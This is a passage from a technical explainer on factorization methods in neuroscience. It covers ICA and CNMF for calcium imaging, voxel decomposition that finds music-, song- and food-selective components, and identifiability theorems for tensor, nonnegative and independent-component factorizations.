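| Cell 2 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
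| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The traditional method is to outline each cell by hand and average the pixels inside the outline. For cell 1 this gives c₁ + c₂/2, where c₁ and c₂ are the two cells' true traces. This leakage, or cross-talk, can make a cell appear to have mixed selectivity. If cell 1 responded only to the stimulus and cell 2 only to the decision, cell 1 would appear to respond to both.

PCA does worse because both of its components mix the cells, as they did for the two neurons earlier. The first, which explains 75% of the variance, has the image (1, 2, 1) and a trace proportional to c₁ + c₂, so it shows both cells at once. The second has the image (1, 0, −1) and a trace proportional to c₁ − c₂, so it shows one cell with negative brightness.

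### Independent components

Mukamel, Nimmerjahn and Schnitzer published an automatic method in 2009 that combines PCA with independent component analysis (ICA). *Toward reconstructing spike trains from large-scale calcium imaging data* (Kwan, 2010) describes the steps. The method keeps the principal components with the most variance, which reduces noise, and applies ICA to correct the PCA axes. It then splits any component whose image contains separate regions, and estimates spike times by matching each trace to a template.

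ICA, which looks for statistically independent signals, first rescales the principal components to equal variance and then rotates them. The method's code (*CellsortICA.m*) chooses the rotation by maximising skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is. A cell that is dark in most frames and bright in a few has a very lopsided trace, and mixing two such traces makes the result more symmetrical. In the three-pixel movie, each cell's trace has a skewness of 2.67, compared with 1.89 for the sum of the two and 0 for their difference, so ICA recovers both cells.

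A weight in the ICA code sets whether the traces, the images, or a blend of the two should be independent. Inscopix, which makes software for this kind of recording, sets the weight for traces to zero by default. The assumption of independence fails for traces when cells fire together and for images when cells overlap. The review *Diving into the brain* therefore warns that the method identifies cells only if their activity is not synchronised and they don't share pixels.

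That rule is too strict, since the 2009 method separated overlapping Purkinje cell dendrites and glia in the mouse cerebellum. But noise makes overlap harder to handle. Suppose the noise in each pixel of the three-pixel movie has the same variance as one cell's trace. The rescaling step then treats noise as signal, and the ICA output for cell 1 contains about a tenth as much of cell 2 as of cell 1, even though the cells are independent.

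In *Simultaneous Denoising, Deconvolution, and Demixing of Calcium Imaging Data*, Pnevmatikakis, Soudry and colleagues (2016) found a more severe version of this problem in a simulation of two heavily overlapping cells. ICA gave some of the shared pixels to only one cell and ignored many others where both cells were bright. The traces contained cross-talk, and they were noisier because they came from fewer pixels.

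Kwan tried the 2009 code on recordings from two other parts of the nervous system. In the visual cortex it found about 90% of the active cells, although which cells it found depended on the number of principal components. In the spinal cord, where neurons fired at high rates and their traces were probably not sparse, it found only some of the active cells.

### Constrained nonnegative matrix factorization

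Pnevmatikakis and colleagues replaced the assumption of independence with facts about cells and indicators. Their method, constrained nonnegative matrix factorization (CNMF), models the movie as

Y = AC + bfᵀ + E

where b is an image of the background, f is the background's brightness over time, and E is noise with its own variance at each pixel. All entries of A, C, b and f must be zero or positive, because light can't be negative. The footprints must also be sparse, since a cell covers only a small part of the image.

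A third constraint describes how the indicator fades:

c(t) = γc(t − 1) + s(t), with s(t) ≥ 0

Here γ is the fraction of brightness that remains from one frame to the next, and s(t) is the new calcium signal from spikes. With γ = 0.8, single spikes in frames 1 and 3 produce the trace 1, 0.8, 1.64, 1.31. Subtracting 0.8 times the previous value from each entry returns 1, 0, 1, 0. This step, called deconvolution, recovers the spikes only up to a scale factor, because the brightness of a single spike is usually unknown. Adding a term γ₂c(t − 2) lets the model include a gradual rise in brightness after each spike.

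Noise in the recording would otherwise produce small false spikes in many frames, so CNMF chooses the trace with the smallest total s(t) among those that fit the recording to within the noise. It estimates the noise from the fastest fluctuations in the recording, where the slow calcium signal contributes little. This estimate determines how much reconstruction error is acceptable, so CNMF doesn't need a penalty weight like the λ of a sparse autoencoder.

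The full procedure is:

1. Estimate the noise of every pixel and the decay parameters.
2. Make a first guess at the cells. The simpler of two procedures blurs the movie with a filter about as wide as a cell body, finds the place where one cell would explain the most variance, fits a footprint and trace there, subtracts them, and repeats.
3. Hold the traces fixed and update the footprints, one pixel at a time.
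4. Hold the footprints fixed and update the traces, one cell at a time.
5. Merge components that overlap and have strongly correlated traces, remove negligible ones, and return to step 3.

For pixel i, step 3 solves

minimise Σⱼ A(i, j) subject to ‖Y(i, :) − A(i, :)C − b(i)fᵀ‖ ≤ σᵢ√T

where σᵢ is the pixel's noise level, T is the number of frames, and A and b are nonnegative. To keep a footprint local, the method considers only the pixels in its previous outline and a narrow margin around it. Step 4 solves the corresponding problem for the traces, minimising the total of s(t).

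As in TCA, alternating updates can stop at a poor solution, so the result depends on the initial guess. When cells are tightly packed and often active together, Pnevmatikakis and colleagues use a different starting procedure, which places a possible cell at every pixel and penalises the number that are active.

In the three-pixel movie, any two components that reconstruct the data exactly must have images of the form

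(α, α + β, β)

Nonnegativity excludes the second principal component, (1, 0, −1), because α and β can't be negative. The first, (1, 2, 1), is nonnegative but three pixels wide. If no cell is wider than two pixels, either α or β must be zero, which leaves only the true footprints, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The trace c₁ then equals the signal at pixel 1, and c₂ equals the signal at pixel 3.

Nonnegativity would be enough to separate the cells in this movie, because each cell is sometimes active alone. But if cell 2 were active only when cell 1 was, the images (1, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 1) would also fit the movie with nonnegative traces, and only the limit on cell size would exclude that pair.

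### Background in one-photon recordings

Two-photon microscopes excite the indicator mostly in a thin layer of tissue. Many experiments with freely moving mice instead use a small one-photon microscope on the animal's head, which collects light from a much thicker volume. In *Efficient and accurate extraction of in vivo calcium signals from microendoscopic video data*, Zhou, Resendez and colleagues (2018) attributed about 90% of the variance in one such recording from the striatum to the background and less than 10% to the cells they were looking for. A single image with one time course can't describe such a background.

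Their extension, CNMF-E, uses the fact that out-of-focus light forms patches much larger than a cell. It predicts the background at each pixel from a ring of pixels around it, with a radius of about two cell diameters. A background patch usually covers both the pixel and the ring, but a cell body at the centre doesn't reach the ring. In matrix form the fluctuating background is

W(Y − AC − b₀1ᵀ)

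where b₀ holds the constant brightness of each pixel, 1 is a column of ones, and W has nonzero weights only for pixels on the ring. The method updates A, C and W in turn.

In a simulation with 200 cells, CNMF-E found all 200, while ICA found 195 and estimated their footprints and traces much less accurately. ICA also pushed the correlations between traces towards zero, which would mislead anyone studying coordinated activity. Ordinary CNMF did worse than CNMF-E even when it started from the true cells, so CNMF-E's advantage came from its background model and not just from a better first guess. In another test, CNMF-E separated two overlapping cells whose traces had a correlation of 0.95.

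The simulated background came from the same sources the model was designed to handle, so these tests favoured it. In the real striatum recording, CNMF-E found 692 components and ICA found 547. Without ground truth, it is unclear how many of the additional components were cells, but many had realistic shapes and the kind of weak signals that ICA tends to miss.

CNMF is still in use. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025) applied it to one-photon recordings from the striatum. Newer methods mostly change the steps around the factorization or relax its constraints. *maskNMF* (2023) denoises and sparsifies the movie before detecting cells, for recordings in which many cells share pixels. *Fast and accessible morphology-free functional fluorescence imaging analysis* (2026) presents a faster version of GraFT, a dictionary-learning method that assumes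 no cell shape and can also analyse signals from blood vessels.

### Checks against people, electrodes and simulations

The most common test is comparison with human annotators. Giovannucci, Friedrich and colleagues (2019), in *CaImAn an open source tool for scalable calcium imaging data analysis*, asked three or four people to mark the active cells in each of nine two-photon movies from mice, then discuss their disagreements and agree on a consensus. CaImAn is a software package built around CNMF, with a batch version that analyses the whole movie at once and an online version that processes it frame by frame.

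The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detected cells that are in the consensus) and recall (the share of consensus cells that the person or program detected).

| Comparison | Average F1 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Individual annotators with the consensus | 0.83–0.87 | 0.69–0.94 |
| Individual annotators with the other annotators' combined labels | 0.82 | 0.68–0.90 |
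| CaImAn batch with the consensus | 0.75 | 0.69–0.78 |
| CaImAn online with the consensus | 0.76 | 0.69–0.82 |

The scores in the first row are biased in the annotators' favor, because each annotator helped to create the consensus. Even so, the annotators disagreed a lot for a task with a physical answer. Faint cells cause most of the difficulty. When Giovannucci and colleagues counted only cells with a strong signal, the average score of the batch version rose from 0.73 to 0.92. Some of its apparent errors were real activity, because CNMF also detects pieces of active dendrite, whereas the annotators marked only round or ring-shaped cell bodies.

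CaImAn uses a neural network, trained on three of the nine movies, to reject footprints that don't look like cells. Including those three movies in the test could have inflated the results, but the batch version averaged about 0.75 both on them and on the other six. Giovannucci and colleagues also tested Suite2p, a competing package, which averaged 0.55 on the eight movies it could process. Developers usually know how to tune their own software better than a rival's, so this gap is weaker evidence than the comparison with people.

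The traces are harder to check than the outlines. CaImAn's traces had an average correlation above 0.9 with the reference traces in every movie, but the reference traces came from running CNMF on the consensus outlines. The high correlation therefore shows that small errors in the outlines have little effect on the traces. It doesn't show whether the traces match the cells' real activity.

Electrical recordings provide a more independent test. Kwan reports that traces from the 2009 ICA method agreed well with simultaneous electrode recordings of spikes. Pnevmatikakis and colleagues tested deconvolution on 207 motor neurons from the spinal cord. They stimulated the axons to send spikes back to the cell bodies at known times, then compared these times with the estimated spikes. Agreement improved with signal quality and with wider time bins, and a slower statistical method was more accurate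 for almost every cell. This experiment tested the decay model but not the separation of overlapping cells.

Electrodes reach only a few cells at a time, so researchers also use simulated movies. *Rapid detection of neurons in widefield calcium imaging datasets after training with synthetic data* describes the simulator NAOMi, which fills a volume with artificial blood vessels, cell bodies, axons and dendrites, and then models how light passes through the tissue. *Improved inference of latent neural states from calcium imaging data* explains that scanning this volume without noise, with one neuron switched on at a time, gives each neuron's true footprint. Regressing the movie on these footprints gives traces free of cell-detection errors. Comparing a method's own traces with these can show how much its detection errors degrade its traces.

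### Split, merged and false cells

Each component is meant to be one cell, so errors are easy to interpret. A method can split a cell across several components, merge several cells into one component, or produce a component that corresponds to no cell. In noisy simulations, Pnevmatikakis and colleagues found that ICA sometimes split a cell in two, and that nonnegative factorization without the other constraints sometimes merged nonadjacent cells.

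CNMF starts with too many components. It then merges those that overlap and have nearly identical traces, and removes those that contribute almost nothing. In a recording from mouse visual cortex, Pnevmatikakis and colleagues started with 300 components, and these steps eliminated 31. One neuron had started as three components. The merging rule would probably also fuse two real cells that overlap and always fire together, and no one could detect the mistake from the movie alone.

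To remove false components, CaImAn applies the neural network and checks that each component's trace rises clearly above the noise and that its footprint resembles the average image from the times when only that component is active. These filters are strict because Giovannucci and colleagues consider a false cell more harmful to later analysis than a missing faint one. The batch version's precision was 0.80 and its recall was 0.72. Automatic filters have not eliminated manual work. *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning* (2026) extracted traces with another program and still removed false positives and duplicates by hand.

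Cells also stay in roughly the same place from day to day, so researchers can look for them again in later recordings. Giovannucci and colleagues matched components across six days of recording by how much their footprints overlapped. Of 686 distinct components, 162 appeared on all six days and 172 on only one. A component that appears on only one day may still be a real cell, since CNMF cannot detect a cell on days when it stays silent.

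### What the physics contributed

Few of the facts that CNMF relies on hold for artificial networks. The hidden units of a language model have no spatial arrangement, so a feature can't have a compact footprint. Their activations can be negative, and a sparse autoencoder usually constrains its codes to be nonnegative but not its directions. No known law describes how a feature's activation decays from one token to the next. The activations also contain no measurement noise from which to set the acceptable reconstruction error, so the researcher has to choose the sparsity penalty λ. A researcher could merge autoencoder features with similar directions and correlated codes, as CNMF merges components, but would have no cell to check the result against.

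The three-pixel movie shows what can go wrong without these facts. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has three hidden units and directions of length 1. In the frame where both cells are active, the code sums to 2.83 if two units represent the cells separately, but only 2.45 if a single unit represents the combined image (1, 2, 1). The sparsity penalty is therefore lower when the third unit represents "both cells active", although there are only two cells. CNMF's limit on cell size excludes this solution.

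Pnevmatikakis and colleagues also had to drop two constraints, locality and the decay model, when they imaged dendrites in the rodent barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. Dendrites stretch across the image and overlap heavily, and their calcium signals decay differently from those of cell bodies. The researchers started from 50 random components, and nonnegativity and sparsity were enough to produce components with brief bursts of activity and branch-like shapes. However, the only check was whether these resembled the bursts and branches visible in the video.

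## Voxel decomposition and category-selective components in human cortex

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly through blood flow, in cubes called voxels that are about two millimetres wide. A pixel in a calcium movie mixes light from a few cells, but the signal from one voxel pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

This pooling can hide a population that prefers one kind of stimulus. Suppose some neurons respond only to music and others respond to any sound with a pitch, such as music or speech, all with strength 1. A voxel with equal parts of both responds with strength 1 to music and 0.5 to speech. A voxel with one part music neurons and three parts pitch neurons responds with strength 1 to music and 0.75 to speech. Neither voxel looks very selective, but three times the first voxel's response minus twice the second's gives 1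 for music and 0 for speech.

Voxel decomposition looks for such combinations across thousands of voxels at once. The data form a matrix D with one row per stimulus and one column per voxel, and the method approximates it as

D ≈ RW

Each column of R is a response profile, with one value per stimulus, and the matching row of W gives the weight of that profile in every voxel. This is X ≈ WZ with rows and columns exchanged, so the response profiles are the components and the voxel weights are the loadings. The fit uses neither stimulus categories nor voxel positions, so if a component responds to one category or occupies one patch of cortex, that pattern comes from the data.

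### Six components for 165 sounds

Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott (2015), in *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition*, played 165 two-second recordings to ten listeners. They started with 280 everyday sounds, dropped those that people could not recognise, kept the 160 that raters heard most often in daily life, and added five clips of foreign speech. The analysis had four steps:

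1. Keep the voxels in and around auditory cortex that responded to sound and gave a consistent response in two separate scans. This left 11,065 voxels, pooled over all listeners.
2. Run PCA on the pooled matrix, keep the N strongest components, and rescale their voxel weights to equal variance.
3. Rotate the components to make the distributions of their weights as far from Gaussian as possible. The algorithm takes two components at a time, tries a grid of angles, and stops when no rotation of any pair helps.
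4. Apply the inverse rotation to the PCA response profiles, so that the product RW stays the same.

The third step relies on the fact that mixtures tend to be more Gaussian than the signals they combine. It assumes that the loadings are non-Gaussian, whereas sparse component analysis makes its assumption about the components. This has a plausible anatomical basis. If neurons with similar preferences sit close together, each population will contribute a lot to a few voxels and little to the rest, which makes the distribution of loadings skewed and sparse. All six components that the researchers found had skewed, sparse loadings, although the algorithm would have accepted any non-Gaussian distribution.

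The rotation also forces the weights of different components to be uncorrelated, although the weights of real populations may be correlated. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a second algorithm that lacks this constraint and assumes gamma-distributed weights. It gave very similar components, as did random subsets of 100 sounds.

Six components explained more than 80% of the replicable variance in the voxels, and adding more made predictions of left-out data worse. The percentages in the table are shares of each component's explainable variance.

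| Component | Strongest responses | Where the weights concentrate | What predicts the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-frequency sounds | Low-frequency part of primary auditory cortex | Acoustic measures (86%) |
| 2 | High-frequency sounds | High-frequency part of primary auditory cortex | Acoustic measures (76%) |
| 3 | Broadband sounds that change quickly | Border of primary auditory cortex | Acoustic measures (68%) |
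| 4 | Sounds with pitch | Border of primary auditory cortex | Acoustic measures (67%) |
| 5 | Speech | To the side of primary auditory cortex | Category labels (over 80%) |
| 6 | Music | In front of and behind primary auditory cortex | Category labels (over 80%) |

The first two components recovered the map of sound frequency that earlier studies had established, a useful check on the method. The speech component responded at least as strongly to foreign languages as to English, the listeners' native language, so it does not depend on understanding the words. Of the 30 sounds that drove the music component most, listeners had classed 28 as music. The other two were wind chimes and a ringtone.

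Eight of the listeners returned for a second experiment with new clips of speech and music, some cut into 30-millisecond pieces and reordered. Because the voxel weights W were already known, the researchers could solve D ≈ RW for the components' responses to the new sounds. Reordering reduced the speech component's response to speech and the music component's response to music, but had little effect on the other four components. *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations* later reused the six components in a similar way, to summarise responses to synthetic sounds.

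Music selectivity was much weaker in the raw voxels. Even in the 10% of voxels with the most significant weights on the music component, that component made up only about half of the total weight, and the pitch component made up another fifth. The speech component made up 70% of the total weight in the corresponding speech voxels, which explains why earlier studies had found speech-selective voxels but few music-selective ones.

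### Untrained listeners, electrodes and song

Boebinger, Norman-Haignere and colleagues (2021) found clear music selectivity in people with almost no musical training. Their study, *Music-selective neural populations arise without musical training*, compared ten such people with ten expert musicians. The music component also responded strongly to unfamiliar genres and to music with rhythm but little pitch, so pitch alone cannot account for it. The selectivity could still be learned, since nearly everyone has spent years listening to music.

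A stronger test uses a different recording method. In *A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex*, Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues (2022) played the same 165 sounds to 15 patients who had electrodes on the brain for clinical reasons, and analysed the 272 electrodes with reliable responses. Electrodes can track how the response changes during each sound, so the data matrix had one row per electrode and one column for each time point in each sound. Because there were too few electrodes to rely on the distribution of weights alone, the researchers required weights and responses to be nonnegative, and the responses to be sparse and smooth over time. Unlike TCA, their model allows a component to have a different time course for each sound.

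The data supported about 15 components, of which the researchers considered ten reliable. Two responded to speech and one to music, although the music component also responded moderately to speech. Together, the electrode components predicted more than 95% of the explainable variance of the speech and music components from the 2015 fMRI study, even though that study measured different people.

Another component responded almost exclusively to music with singing. Its response to sung music was larger than its responses to speech and instrumental music added together. A mixture of speech and music populations would produce only the sum, so imperfect demixing of the two cannot explain this component. The fMRI components could not predict its responses.

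Individual electrodes showed the same preferences without any decomposition, but unevenly:

| Preference | Electrodes | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 173 | 14 |
| Music | 11 | 4 |
| Song | 7 | 3 |

The decomposition still found the song component when the researchers removed all seven song-selective electrodes, and when they removed any one patient. It no longer found the component when they removed all three patients who had such electrodes, which took out 122 of the 272 electrodes. A regression that used the category labels still found it when tested on held-out sounds, so the song signal was present in the remaining patients but too weak for an unsupervised method to isolate.

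The word "song" also goes slightly beyond the evidence. All the sung music among the 165 sounds had instrumental backing, so the component might respond to a voice combined with instruments rather than to singing itself.

*Speech and music recruit frequency-specific distributed and overlapping cortical networks* reports different results, based on electrode recordings in 18 patients. In most regions, the high-frequency responses to speech and music were shared in every patient. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because the study classed a region as shared whenever it contained a combination of selective and shared channels. A region with separate speech and music populations side by side would therefore count as shared, whereas voxel decomposition is designed to separate such populations.

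### Photographs and an unexpected food component

In *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022) applied the same idea to the ventral visual pathway, the part of the visual system that recognises objects. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains fMRI recordings of eight people who each viewed thousands of colour photographs.

In pilot analyses, the 2015 method gave components with both positive and negative weights. A population's share of a voxel can't be negative, so Khosla and colleagues switched to nonnegative matrix factorization, which also works for overlapping cells in calcium imaging. They used a Bayesian version that favours small values by placing an exponential prior on every weight and response.

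1. Standardise each voxel's responses, average the three viewings of each photograph, and subtract the voxel's lowest response so that no entry is negative.
2. Factor each person's matrix separately, 50 times from different starting points, and combine the components that recur. A score that penalises extra parameters favoured about 20 components per person.
3. Compare the response profiles across people, using the photographs that everyone saw. Take the best-matching set of components, remove it, and repeat.

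Only five sets of components matched well between people, with an average correlation of at least 0.5. Four responded to scenes, faces, text and bodies, and the fifth responded to food. Researchers already knew of specialised regions for the first four categories, and the weights for those components were highest in the expected places, such as the fusiform face area for faces.

Khosla and colleagues first analysed four of the eight people. They then registered their hypotheses and methods, repeated the analysis on the other four, and found the same five components. The components from the first group explained about half of the replicable variance in the second group's reliable voxels.

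Mixing within voxels helps explain why earlier searches missed the food response. The component's response had an average correlation of 0.53 with ratings of how prominent food was in each photograph, compared with 0.41 for the 1% of voxels with the largest weights on the component. For the face component, demixing made no significant difference.

### How free of hypotheses?

Neither fit used the labels "speech" or "food", and the food component did not arise simply because the photographs contained a lot of food. Khosla and colleagues assembled a subset with equal numbers of photographs from nine categories, including faces, food, aeroplanes, clocks and giraffes, and chose food images that looked unlike one another. Only faces and food produced strongly selective components. The full set of photographs also produced no food component in early visual areas, so the images alone cannot create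 one.

But choices at every stage of the analysis can change the result, and the most important is the choice of stimuli. Suppose one population responds to food and another to warm colours, and their profiles have a correlation of 0.9 across the photographs. If their weights vary independently and by equal amounts across voxels, the difference between the two profiles accounts for only (1 − 0.9)/2, or 5%, of the variance. A decomposition could easily miss this difference in the noise and return a single component for warm-coloured food. Similarly, Norman-Haignere and colleagues did not vary the location of the sounds in their experiments, so they could not have found a component for location.

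The number of components depends on the measurement as well as the brain. Norman-Haignere and colleagues say that the six auditory components do not imply six dimensions in auditory cortex, because noise, the resolution of fMRI and the variety of sounds all limit how many the analysis can detect. The electrode study found more components with the same sounds. In vision, the score used to set the number of components gave about 20 for the full set of photographs and seven for the nine-category subset.

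Requiring components to match across people removed about 15 of each person's 20 visual components. Some of these were probably noise, but others may have been real features of one person's brain. Nonnegativity also depends on where zero is set. Subtracting each voxel's minimum sets zero at its weakest response to any photograph, which is not the same as no response.

The components are named after the decomposition, and the names are hypotheses. Khosla and colleagues looked at the 25 photographs that drove each component most, then asked online raters to score the photographs for the categories that seemed to fit. A high correlation between a component's responses and these scores supports its name, but cannot rule out another description that nobody rated.

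### What the label "food" leaves out

Food in photographs tends to have warm, saturated colours, rounded shapes and rich textures. The food component's correlation with food ratings remained high, at 0.58, after Khosla and colleagues removed the effects of these properties. The component also responded more to cool-coloured food than to warm-coloured objects in all eight people, and more to food than to nonfood images that an image-recognition network represented similarly.

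They then trained a model to predict the component's response to any image and ran it on 1.2 million photographs. The thousand photographs with the highest predicted responses all contained food, even when the images were in greyscale. This covers a much wider range of images, but the results are predictions rather than measurements, and the model may be unreliable for pictures very different from those in the original dataset it was trained on.

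After accounting for food, the component still correlated weakly (0.16) with how typical an image's colours are of objects rather than backgrounds. Its weights were also largest in roughly the same voxels that responded to colour saturation in nonfood images (the two maps had a correlation of about 0.4).

Other analyses soon found food responses as well. *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2023) identified two food-selective regions, and another team linked the food response to colour-biased areas. All three groups used the Natural Scenes Dataset, so their agreement shows that the result does not depend on one analysis method, but not that it holds for other people or images. Khosla and colleagues also checked a second dataset, BOLD5000. They located the component using its known responses to photographs that the two datasets share, then confirmed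 that it preferred food in the remaining photographs. This shows that the component generalises to new people, but it is weaker evidence than finding the component again without using those responses.

The most informative follow-up came from the same laboratory. Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024, *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*) scanned six new people, estimated the component's voxel weights from 50 of the original photographs, and measured its response to other images.

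| Images | Response to food compared with nonfood |
|---|---|
| Other photographs from the original dataset | Higher |
| The same photographs in greyscale | Very similar to the colour versions |
| Tabletops and similar scenes within reach | Higher, but by less |
| Single objects cut out on a white background | Not higher |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the component does not respond to all images of food and that its response may depend on the surroundings. The greyscale result counts against a simple colour explanation. The cut-out result is a problem for the food label, because the cut-out images still show food, only on a white background.

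*Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* proposes that the visual cortex responds to food as an object that people pick up and use. It notes that none of the three studies of the Natural Scenes Dataset reported selectivity for tools, although the photographs include scissors and cutlery. Khosla and colleagues suggest that tool responses may lie on the side of the brain, outside the area they analysed. If the nonfood cut-outs in the 2024 experiment were also graspable, the account would explain why they evoked as much activity as food, but it would not by itself explain why the preference for food returned in whole scenes.

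Researchers are also testing food responses outside the original dataset. *Cross-Species and Cross-Modality Studies of Food-Specific Brain Regions* describes fMRI responses to Chinese foods like baozi and Western foods like pizza. Bao and Gong (2025) used an animal model in *Food-Specific Areas in Primate Inferotemporal Cortex* because nobody had recorded from individual neurons in the human food regions. Such recordings could show directly whether single neurons prefer food or whether the preference appears only in the signal pooled across many neurons.

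## When a factorization has only one solution

The voxel studies identified their axes by assuming that the weights were non-Gaussian or nonnegative. Each assumption determines the axes only under certain conditions, which mathematicians have worked out for each type of factorization.

Without further assumptions, a factorization is not unique because of the rotation ambiguity, meaning that an invertible matrix R can mix the components without changing the reconstruction. An assumption about the components makes the factorization unique, or identifiable, when the only matrices R that satisfy the assumption are those that reorder or rescale the components.

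### Tensors

In the earlier TCA example, two components had the loadings (3, 1) and (1, 3), and only the first doubled over the session. One early trial and one late trial are enough to determine these loadings. Each component keeps its time course, so a single matrix M turns the early activity into the late activity at every time point. M has rows (2.125, −0.375) and (0.375, 0.875), and a researcher can calculate it from the recording alone.

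M doubles vectors along (3, 1), leaves vectors along (1, 3) unchanged, and turns all others. The loadings are therefore the eigenvectors of M, and their directions are unique because the growth factors, 2 and 1, differ. If both components doubled, every nonzero vector would be an eigenvector.

Kruskal's theorem covers any number of components. It uses the k-rank of a matrix, which *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) defines as the largest number k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. If two columns are parallel, the k-rank is 1, however many other columns there are. A TCA solution with R components is unique if the k-ranks of the neuron weights, time courses and trial amplitudes satisfy

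k_W + k_B + k_A ≥ 2R + 2

For three components with all k-ranks equal to 3, the sum is 9 and the condition requires 8, so the solution is unique. If two components have the same trial amplitudes, k_A falls to 1, the sum is 7, and the condition fails. Writing w for neuron weights, b for time courses and a for the shared amplitudes, the two components add up to

w₁b₁a + w₂b₂a = ½(w₁ + w₂)(b₁ + b₂)a + ½(w₁ − w₂)(b₁ − b₂)a

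The right-hand side is also a sum of two valid TCA components. Any other invertible mixture of w₁ and w₂ works if b₁ and b₂ change to compensate, so the pair is as ambiguous as in PCA.

Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary in general, as *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) notes. It is also necessary for two or three components, according to *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors* (2013). For larger models, *Kruskal's theorem* (2009) gives a simpler necessary condition, that every k-rank be at least 2. The firing sequence of 50 neuron pairs described earlier violates it because all 50 components share their trial amplitudes, which makes one k-rank equal to 1. The sequence also misses Kruskal's condition by one, since its k-ranks sum to 50 + 50 + 1 = 101 and the condition requires 102.

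### Nonnegative matrices

Nonnegativity can still leave many rotations possible. In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, Donoho and Stodden (2003) treat the problem geometrically. If the components can't be negative, the loadings are the edges of a cone that contains all the data. If the loadings can't be negative either, the cone must lie where every neuron's rate is zero or positive. Many cones can meet both requirements.

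Suppose two neurons have the rates (4, 2), (7, 5), (5, 5) and (2, 4) at four moments. For two neurons, a single number gives the direction of each point, namely the second neuron's share of the total rate, so the cones fit on a line:

```
Share of neuron 2   0         0.25                0.75      1
Data                             x   x  x      x
First cone          [---------------------------------------]
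Second cone                   [-------------------]
```

The edges of the first cone are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron is its own component. The edges of the second are (3, 1) and (1, 3), so both neurons take part in both components. Both cones, and every cone between them, reconstruct the data exactly.

The ambiguity disappears only if the factors contain enough zeros or near-zeros. *Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) proves a necessary condition. For every pair of components A and B, some neuron must take part in A but not B, and another in B but not A. Each component must also be active at some moment when the other is not. With two components this condition is also sufficient, as *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) notes. The three-pixel calcium movie meets the condition because each cell has a pixel of its own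 and is sometimes active alone.

Donoho and Stodden proved uniqueness for larger problems under two assumptions. One is separability, which means that every part of an image has at least one pixel that belongs to no other part. The other is that the dataset contains the parts in all combinations of their possible positions. *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) makes a small correction to the theorem by requiring each part to have more than two positions. With only two positions each, two single-pixel parts produce four possible images, which can be factorized using either the four single pixels or the four whole images as components.

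One test of the theorem used 256 drawings of a stick figure whose four limbs could each take four positions. The algorithm recovered all 16 limb positions, but traces of the torso appeared in several of them. Every drawing contains the torso and exactly one position of each limb, so taking some brightness from the torso and adding it to all four positions of one limb leaves every drawing unchanged. A neuron's baseline firing, which never stops, creates the same problem.

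According to *Partial Identifiability*, most datasets don't meet the strong condition that both factors are separable, but weaker conditions can suffice. Laurberg and colleagues give an example with three components, six neurons and six moments. Every neuron takes part in two components, with weights 1 and α, and every moment has two active components, with strengths 1 and α, so neither factor is separable. The factorization is unique at α = 0.3 but not at α = 0.5, where the factors can be rotated without producing negative numbers. At α = 0.3 the data matrix has no zeros, so the example contradicts Donoho and Stodden's earlier argument that strictly positive data always allow many solutions. Their claim does hold when there are as many components as neurons, as in the line picture.

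In the analysis that produced the food component, Khosla and colleagues subtracted each voxel's lowest response, so every voxel has at least one zero. Some of the zeros that narrow the choice of solutions may therefore come from the preprocessing rather than from the brain.

### Independent sources

In *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, Comon (1994) described ICA as an extension of PCA, which imposes independence only up to second order, meaning that its components are uncorrelated. After these components are rescaled to equal variance, only a rotation remains unknown, and independence has to determine it. In *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, Wang and Seigal (2024) state Comon's theorem that, with equally many sources and measurements, the mixing matrix is unique if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

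Two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance form a round cloud of points. Rotating the cloud leaves its distribution unchanged, so the rotated signals are also independent Gaussians, statistically identical to the originals. The stimulus s and decision d in the running example instead form the four corners of a square, and rotating the square by 45 degrees gives the signals s + d and s − d, which are dependent.

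By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums must be Gaussian. A rotation that mixes two sources gives both of them nonzero weights in both outputs. The outputs can therefore be independent only if both sources are Gaussian, so a single Gaussian source does not make the factorization ambiguous.

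Full independence is a demanding assumption for brain signals. In *Beyond independent component analysis*, Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) show that a weaker condition, pairwise mean independence, is generally enough for a unique solution. Under this condition, knowing the value of one source does not change the expected value of another. Dropping this requirement for even one ordered pair of sources generally makes the solution non-unique.

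But the weaker assumption, mean independence, is not enough to identify s and d. The mixed signals s + d and s − d are also mean independent, since each averages zero whatever the value of the other. Ribot and colleagues' conditions exclude this case. With fourth-order statistics, the sources must all have different fourth cumulants (a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are), and s and d both have a fourth cumulant of −2.

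ICA can also recover the mixing matrix when there are more sources than measurements, up to a limit. If no source is Gaussian, the mixing matrix is unique as long as no two of its columns are parallel. With one Gaussian source and a typical mixing matrix, 10 measurements are enough for at least 45 sources. Wang and Seigal point out that the sources themselves cannot be recovered in this case, because many combinations of source values give the same measurements. If the sources are sparse, it can be possible to recover both them and the mixing matrix.

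### Sparse dictionaries

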